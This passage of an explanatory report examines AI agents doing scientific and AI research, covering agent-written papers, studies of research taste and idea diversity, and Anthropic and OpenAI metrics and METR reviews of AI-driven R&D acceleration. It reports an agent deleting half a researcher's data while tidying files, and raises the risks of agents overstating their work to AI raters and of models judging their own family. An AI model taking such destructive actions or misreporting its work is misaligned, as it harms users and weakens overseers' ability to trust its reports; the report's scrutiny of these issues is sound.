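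To check whether the model or the software around it was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement, but it made no novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its chosen method at scale or writing the paper. The researchers did not repeat the personas experiment with this model.

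Two questions are too few to establish how well agents do research in general. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are among the study's co-authors. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they published the reviews so others can judge them. The specific objections in the reviews are more persuasive than the scores. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

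### A pilot study of political refusals

In *The Train Has Left the Station* (2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, the political scientists Solomon Messing and Joshua Tucker describe using coding agents to build a pilot study of which political prompts language models refuse to address. The study covered five leading models and five languages. The agents developed the infrastructure and the pipeline for collecting data, analysing it and reporting the results.

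The article describes the pilot in one sentence, without reporting refusal rates or explaining what the researchers checked. The pilot is therefore evidence that agents can build such a study quickly, but not that its results are right. Messing and Tucker generally approve or change an agent's plan before it starts, then ask agents to review the output and run further checks. Agents can also do damage unrelated to their reasoning about the subject. When Messing asked one to tidy up some files, it deleted half of the data, though he eventually recovered it.

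A study of refusals can go wrong without producing an error message. The prompts have to mean the same thing in every language, and someone has to decide what counts as a refusal, including whether a model that changes the subject has refused. If a Claude agent wrote the prompts, it might word them more mildly on subjects that Claude avoids, and the study would find too few refusals. A political scientist who speaks the language could catch this by reading the prompts.

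Later studies of the same question show how much the design matters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares political requests with non-political ones to separate political censorship from a general tendency to refuse, which a pipeline that counted only political refusals could not do. The paper finds only limited evidence that Chinese-developed models as a group have a distinctive pattern of political refusals, although these models were sensitive to China's domestic politics.

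The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), it reports that the models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), says that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising Thailand's king or China's leader. These findings suggest that the pilot's question was worthwhile, but they can't confirm results that its authors did not report.

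### Why acceptance and correctness are different tests

Reviewers judge whether a paper is new, clear and interesting as well as whether its argument is sound, but they rarely rerun the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. The decisions also depend a good deal on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

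Acceptance therefore does not show that a paper is right, and a rejected paper can still be partly right. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible score, but wrote that in his own experience the signals the agent tested do not work. The agent had reported its failed tests honestly but drew too broad a conclusion from them. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that a review can be useful to an author even if it misses a known error.

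Checking correctness means comparing a paper with the code and data behind it, as the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) does. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, and submitted the 135 resulting papers with all their files. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, first checked research integrity, for example whether the numbers in a paper matched the recorded outputs and whether the code did what the paper described. It then checked whether the work was complete and met the standard a scientist in the field would expect.

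*Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses these papers and reports that 21 of the 135 passed the integrity check and none passed all three checks. The standard is strict, because a paper fails a check if it misses a single counted criterion. If a check had 20 criteria and an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, the agent would pass 36% of the time. The judge model assessed each paper four times, which reduces its random errors but not its consistent ones. Even so, a conference reviewer who saw only the finished papers would have missed many of the problems that the integrity check can find.

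### More papers and more false findings

With agents, papers take much less work to produce, but people still have to review them. Messing and Tucker had an agent write a twenty-page report on how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The agent finished in under an hour, including the statistical analyses and replication files. Messing and Tucker cite a study in *Science* that estimated a 36% rise in output among authors who used language models for writing help. The study's data ended in July 2024, before today's coding agents existed. Kevin Munger, a political scientist and journal editor, has predicted that submissions to top political science journals will rise by 50% in a year.

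Journals could use AI reviewers to cope, but a reviewer as lenient as the AI Scientist's would accept many of the papers that journals most need to reject. Acceptances also become less informative when papers are cheap to produce because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

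The same problem affects statistical results. Messing and Tucker warn of "collective p-hacking", in which hundreds of researchers use agents to search the same dataset. If they tested 400 nonexistent effects at the usual 5% threshold, about 20 would appear significant, and readers might see only those 20. Agents could also help prevent this, since they make it easier to write an analysis plan in advance, replicate other people's work and run checks that researchers used to skip.

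Software can catch an invented reference by looking it up in a database, and the AI Scientist takes its citations from one. It is harder to catch a citation of a real paper that does not support the claim, because someone has to read the paper. Lu and colleagues found inaccurate citations even though the system had access to a database.

### Authorship and disclosure

*Nature* announced in 2023 that it would not credit a language model as an author, because a model cannot take responsibility for a paper. The article on the AI Scientist therefore lists the human researchers as its authors. But the five papers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* list "Autonomous Research Agents" as their author, which leaves readers unsure whom to hold responsible for a mistake.

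Lu and colleagues withdrew their successful workshop paper because they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it. Messing and Tucker expect declarations of AI use to become as common as declarations of conflicts of interest. They think authors should declare when AI has drafted a paper or run its analyses, but not when a word processor has completed their sentences. They leave open which uses of coding agents authors should declare.

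Kirgis and colleagues disclose their use of AI in fairly detailed terms. They say they used it to copyedit their paper, help write code and analyse the agents' logs, and that they checked the output and take full responsibility for it. A paper written by an agent would need to disclose more, including how many other papers the system produced and whether a person reran the experiments.

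## Who chooses the research questions

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose the problem. Even Kirgis and colleagues, who left almost everything else to their agents, gave them questions that human researchers had already thought worth months of work. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose well. It covers large choices, such as which problem deserves a year's work, and small ones, such as what to check next when a result looks odd. Small choices are easier to test, because a researcher often finds out within hours whether she chose well.

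### Anthropic's next-step test

For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tested Claude on small research choices. The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

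Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, or about 17 more of the 129 moments. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the 64% does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic itself warns that the comparison is not like for like. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions had room for improvement and the rest were strong, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat her about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if more than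 two thirds of her decisions had room for improvement.

Anthropic ran the second test to check the judge for bias, and it shows that the judge doesn't always prefer Claude's proposals. But hindsight could explain much of the difference between the two results. The judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's step, while nobody had tried Claude's proposal. The researcher's step was a known mistake in the first test and a known success in the second, so a judge that relied heavily on outcomes would favour Claude in the first test and the researcher in the second, however good the proposals were.

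Hindsight should affect all the models similarly, so the test is better for comparing models with one another than with people. Anthropic mainly uses it to compare models. Self-preference could still exaggerate the improvement in newer Claude models if their proposals are more convincing to a Claude judge. To check, Anthropic could have outside researchers judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them, or carry out both steps in a sample of cases.

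The test also covered only steps within a problem that someone had already chosen. A company that let a model decide whether a project should continue would be relying on a kind of judgement that Anthropic did not test. Anthropic says that people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

### Judging ideas on paper

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a larger choice, that of deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, and Baig was in its fellowship programme. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the resulting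 answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance with so few pairs.

A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. The answers are also only the researchers' preferences, so a model would lose marks for recognizing a good proposal that they had underrated.

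Researchers had already found that experts' opinions of untested ideas are unreliable. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each on prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better answers. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written them.

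The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8, but the overall scores were about the same. The human writers had spent an average of only five and a half hours on their ideas, and most came up with them on the spot. On average, they ranked them around the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the AI ideas were not being compared with their best work. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best model judge agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time.

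### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

The same team then tested some of the ideas in practice. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics, without saying whether a person or an AI system had written it. They carried out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, spending an average of 103 hours and writing a short paper on each. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

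| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

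Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards, they could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the AI plans were also unrealistic. One excited the first reviewers by proposing to hire native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

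Part of the fall may be due to chance. In the full 2024 study, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be about 0.4 points more effective than the human ones, but among the 43 ideas that researchers later carried out, the expected gap was 1.2 points. If the extra 0.8 points came from unusually generous first reviews, they would account for nearly half of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' falls in effectiveness, though the remaining 1 point would still be a large difference.

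The ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, so newer models might do better. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues tested six models released since then, though not the leading companies' strongest ones. They gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, including automated research, and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers people published between January and August 2026. Researchers' papers also differ from one another, so the team used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human baseline. The AI proposals' overlap with those papers was 26% of that baseline for cited literature and 18% for ideas.

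The agents were more likely to pick the same problem as a human paper than the same solution. For example, some language models are slow because they keep loading different parts of themselves into memory. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that selects the parts to reuse recent ones. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need, while another was nearly the same as the paper's solution.

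Overlap with human papers doesn't measure quality, so Zhong and colleagues also had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without telling them which were which. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 20 points lower than the papers for expected success, but only 4 points lower for presentation. Proposals that resembled no human paper had the lowest expected success, which suggests that most of them were not good ideas that people had overlooked. However, the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so prejudice against AI could have lowered the proposals' ratings. The human ideas also had an advantage because researchers had already tried them, and many ideas that fail never become papers.

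In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, a separate team at the German research centre CISPA (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the references and general direction of 152 conference papers and asked it for ideas. Even its best idea for each paper scored an average of only 0.29 out of 1 for similarity to the human idea. These best ideas fully matched 42% of the details of the research problem but only 12% of the details of the method. Other researchers given the same material might also have had different ideas, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate poor taste.

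Model judges may not be able to filter out bad research ideas. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, each labeled for soundness using conference reviewers' scores. According to Zhong and colleagues, its results show that model judges rate unsound ideas as sound.

### Choosing questions about society

In May, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its in-house group for studying AI's effects on the world. The agenda includes the questions of how law firms will train senior lawyers once AI does the junior work, and whether people who all consult the same few models will start to think alike. Researchers can at least try out a proposed method for training AI, but no experiment can show which of these two questions is more important to study.

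The agenda has four parts. The first covers how AI spreads through the economy and who gains from it. The second covers threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and how society can withstand them. The third covers how AI systems affect the people and institutions that use them, and the fourth covers AI systems that do research, including research on their own successors. The institute developed the questions with staff across Anthropic and with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic working for humanity's long-term benefit. The agenda describes no role for Claude in choosing the questions, though staff may have used it for drafting without mentioning it. Anthropic invites feedback and says it will revise the list, but the company decides what to change.

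The wording of a question can favour a developer even when nobody intends it to. One item is about what determines whether a country or city can get access to AI, given that a small number of companies develop it. This treats the concentration of AI development as a background fact, whereas a competition regulator might ask whether so few companies should control the technology. The part on threats is mostly about how society can become more resilient. This puts more of the burden on everyone except developers than a question about which models a company should refuse to release.

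The list also includes questions that could embarrass Anthropic or reduce its power, such as whether AI will lead large firms to monitor their workers more, who should be able to slow down AI research if it begins to accelerate out of control, and how people outside AI companies could study the use of AI. But it has no questions about the energy AI consumes, the use of copyrighted work in training, or whether companies should build more powerful systems at all. Anthropic has said elsewhere, however, that the world should have the option to pause AI development, and that the institute will study how to verify such a pause.

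A company's researchers will naturally ask about what they can see from inside it. The risk is that other researchers will adopt the same questions, because the company has the data and pays for fellowships to work on them. Few Americans in the Public Record survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting outside groups, such as trade unions and consumer organisations, choose some of the questions, and by giving those groups the data to answer them.

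### Whether models narrow the choice of topics

A company's models can also influence which questions researchers outside its control choose to study, because those researchers ask the models for ideas. If the models tend to suggest the same things, many researchers may work on similar questions. This would be the monoculture that Messeri and Crockett warned about.

Language models repeat themselves when generating research ideas. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had their agent write 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), Tang and Yang had agents generate 219,655 ideas in twelve fields, including economics and sociology. Each agent started from five related papers and was told to propose something new. Within the same research area, the AI ideas were 7.5% less varied in meaning than human papers.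 The AI ideas were also about a fifth closer to their starting papers than later human papers were. They covered 28.5% of the following year's most common research topics, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same starting papers.

A 7.5% difference is modest, and four of the five models were fairly small. But GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the study, had a bigger shortfall of about 11%, so more capable models won't necessarily suggest a wider range of ideas.

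In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. Si, Chu and colleagues likewise classed 78% of their agents' ideas as combinations of the references.

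The set-up probably exaggerates this preference. Chen, Zhao and Cohan gave the models a handful of papers and told them to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that combine the papers. The human researchers had also read other work, talked to colleagues and seen experiments fail. But people often ask a model for ideas by pasting in a few papers, so the result is still relevant to how researchers use models.

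Assigning topics can help, as different starting points did in Anthropic's first alignment experiment. When Zhong and colleagues gave each agent its own topic, most models drew on a much wider range of literature. But even then, no model's proposals had ideas as varied as those in the human papers.

These experiments measure what models suggest, and researchers can ignore a suggestion. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyzes published research instead. Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, the use of AI was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. The study covers AI tools of all kinds, most of them older than today's language models, and a correlation can't show that the tools caused the narrowing. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers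 and received almost five times as many citations, so they would have had good reason to keep using it even if it narrowed their field.

The same study found that AI-assisted work moves towards the areas with the most data. In research on AI's social effects, that would favour questions that researchers can answer from chat logs over questions about people who have given up AI or never used it.

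## Measuring how much AI contributes to its own development

People may still choose most of the research questions at AI companies while AI does much of the remaining work. Published experiments can't show how much of the work AI does, because companies choose which experiments to publish. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing figures on AI's part in their research as a whole. Some measure how much work AI does, and others measure how much faster staff think they work with it. Neither directly measures whether AI models are improving faster, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems.

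### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. The share of work that Claude "led", meaning that it worked at AL4 under a person's supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work that month was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

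According to Mint, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. These records are unlikely to cover all work evenly, because an agent's work is usually logged, while a researcher may abandon a bad idea over lunch without writing anything down. If the records capture more of what agents do than of what people do, the index will overstate AI's share of the work.

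To turn records like these into a percentage, someone has to divide the work into tasks, decide how much each task counts and rate each one. The headline figure is then:

share led by AI = weight of tasks rated AL4 or AL5 ÷ weight of all tasks

How tasks are weighted can matter as much as how they are rated. Suppose that in one week an agent fixes nine small bugs from brief requests, while a researcher spends 40 hours redesigning a training run with occasional help from AI. If every task counts equally, AI led 90% of the work. If tasks are weighted by how long they would take a person, and each bug would have taken half an hour, AI led about 10%.

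Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is self-referential. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is especially hard to judge from records, because an agent may seem to have completed a task from one broad request when a colleague had already worked out the approach in a meeting.

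The table shows how much errors of one level could matter. It assumes the index put 8% of the work below AL3, 66% at AL3 and 26% at AL4, which fits the published figures.

| Error in the ratings | True share led by AI |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| One in ten AL3 tasks rated AL4 | 19% |
| One in five AL3 tasks rated AL4 | 10% |
| Every task rated one level too high | 0% |
| Every task rated one level too low | 92% |

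However, a constant error can't explain the rise since February. If half the work had been at AL3 in February and the rater had put one in five of those tasks at AL4, the index would have shown at least 10%, but it showed less than 1%. This assumes that Anthropic used the same method for both months. The error could still have grown if newer agents describe their work more confidently and the rater accepts their descriptions without checking them.

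Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company to monitor figures like this one. The evaluators could check a random sample of Claude's ratings by interviewing the people who worked on those tasks, and could apply the same version of the rater to the records from both months.

Even with perfect ratings, the share of work that AI leads can rise because AI adds work. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it doesn't account for how AI changes what a company works on. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of software error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude the company would probably have left most of the errors unfixed.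 If people lead 100 days of research at a company and AI agents then add 35 days of tidying up, AI leads 26% of the work, although the research is going no faster.

### Code written by AI

A simpler measure, and Anthropic's best known, is the share of code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote. According to Anthropic, this share was more than 80% in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Pistillo and colleagues note that it was above 90% by November. The share can't rise much further, so it will be of little use for measuring future progress. It can also rise without any gain in speed if engineers let Claude write code that they would have written just as quickly.

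In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The 20% of code not credited to Claude would alone be about 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, yet engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then. Anthropic explains that the uncredited code includes automatically generated lines and some of Claude's work that its system fails to credit.

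Faster coding has a limited effect on research because coding is only part of the job. Engineers describe this limit with Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI helps with, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding took half the time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster, and it would only go twice as fast even if coding took no time.

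Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, applied similar reasoning to the eightfold rise. If each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, and that work initially takes half of researchers' time, faster coding can at most double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they now write more code for each project. The additional code may include useful work, such as extra tests, as well as waste. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his analysis. One commenter on the analysis reported that AI made it easier to try out product ideas in code, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.

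People can become the slowest part of AI development. Anthropic says human code review is already a bottleneck, and Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI measures its agents' work in agent workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous work by AI. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents had still worked fewer hours than people. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a later OpenAI figure for this ratio of 5.7, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least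 four agents at once.

This measures the work that goes into research rather than its results. If ten agents attempt the same repair and nine fail, the work of all ten counts. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equation, a famous mathematical problem, which occupied around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that amounts to about 110,000 eight-hour workdays.

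Spending has the same weakness. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. For the tenth of researchers who used agents most, the cost was at least $23,000 a day. A researcher might spend more because the agents have become more useful, or because they repeat unproductive work for longer.

The share of tasks that agents finish without help is a more informative measure. In September, OpenAI reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 35% of such tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% to 46%.

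Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average therefore depends on which tasks staff give agents, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix as the models improved. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were coding, its success rate would be 52%. If staff gave it four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would be 68%, even if the agent had not improved at either.

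Work that AI agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A fair measure of time saved would subtract the time people spend writing requests, checking results and correcting them.

OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per researcher, among those who ran any, reached a record in August. But researchers had more computing power by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. More experiments also don't guarantee more discoveries, particularly if researchers now test weak ideas they would once have ruled out.

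OpenAI's finished models show a much smaller change than its use of agents. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's pace is about 17% higher, while its use of agents rose elevenfold. The comparison is rough because the periods and versions of the index differ, and some recent research has yet to reach a finished model. Still, the difference is far smaller than one would expect if agent workdays measured progress.

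### Staff estimates and METR's objections

Researchers can notice productivity gains that a count of code or agent hours would miss. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent thought they produced around four times as much with it as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat smaller.

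An earlier trial by METR shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. An article in Japanese, IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか*, describes how METR had 16 experienced programmers do their usual work and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them take 19% longer, but afterwards they believed it had sped them up by 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than today's models, so the trial doesn't show that agents slow people down now.

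OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, and a team's output is proportional to its size, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This doesn't refute Anthropic's fourfold estimate, because the respondents worked at a different company with different models. But losing colleagues is easier to picture than a multiplier, so people may have answered OpenAI's question more carefully.

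Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also used a staff survey as part of its evidence that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the lack of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when it summarised the results, which matters more in a small sample.

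METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, although AI could make research much faster, and so add to the danger, well before then. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

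Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR published a second assessment that took the planned changes into account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still criticized the survey and the neglect of partial automation. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer a finer range of answers, change the framing and report other evidence that might give earlier warning.

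By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model were saying in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up isn't the company's. By Amdahl's law, a true twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would only about double the overall speed.

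### Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

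This finding is compatible with an index of 26%. If the work Claude led had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, AI would also have to save people a lot of time on work they still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that this is mainly how AI speeds up their research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

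From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated the pace of progress at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The benchmark evidence was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

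The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders who see only public models may therefore notice an acceleration late. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

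METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure, and thought other causes had been important in late 2025. It also warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

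The policy threshold applies only to the acceleration that comes from AI. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. On the same assumptions, the total pace would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to raise it to 2. METR's range includes 2.25, which helps explain why people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, based on her reading of the report and the policy.

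Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

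The second reason is serious, but it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It was also willing to criticise Anthropic. After comparing the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

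METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and was not confident. Forecasts based on the automation index should be at least as cautious. Mowshowitz quotes one such forecast, by Benjamin Todd, that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such a forecast assumes that AI will take over the tasks that still need people as easily as it took over the earlier ones.

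Anthropic's position changed between September and November. Pistillo and colleagues report that, in a 2 November amendment to its registration for a stock market listing, the company said it may soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Three days later, McCandlish promised a company report on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stands against its policy. Readers can compare Anthropic's estimate with METR's only if Anthropic states which earlier period is its baseline and how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI.

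## Models evaluating models of their own family

When AI companies release models more often, their staff have less time to test each one. They can save time by having a model do some of the testing, and the most convenient model is usually one of their own. In early 2026, Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the model's system card.

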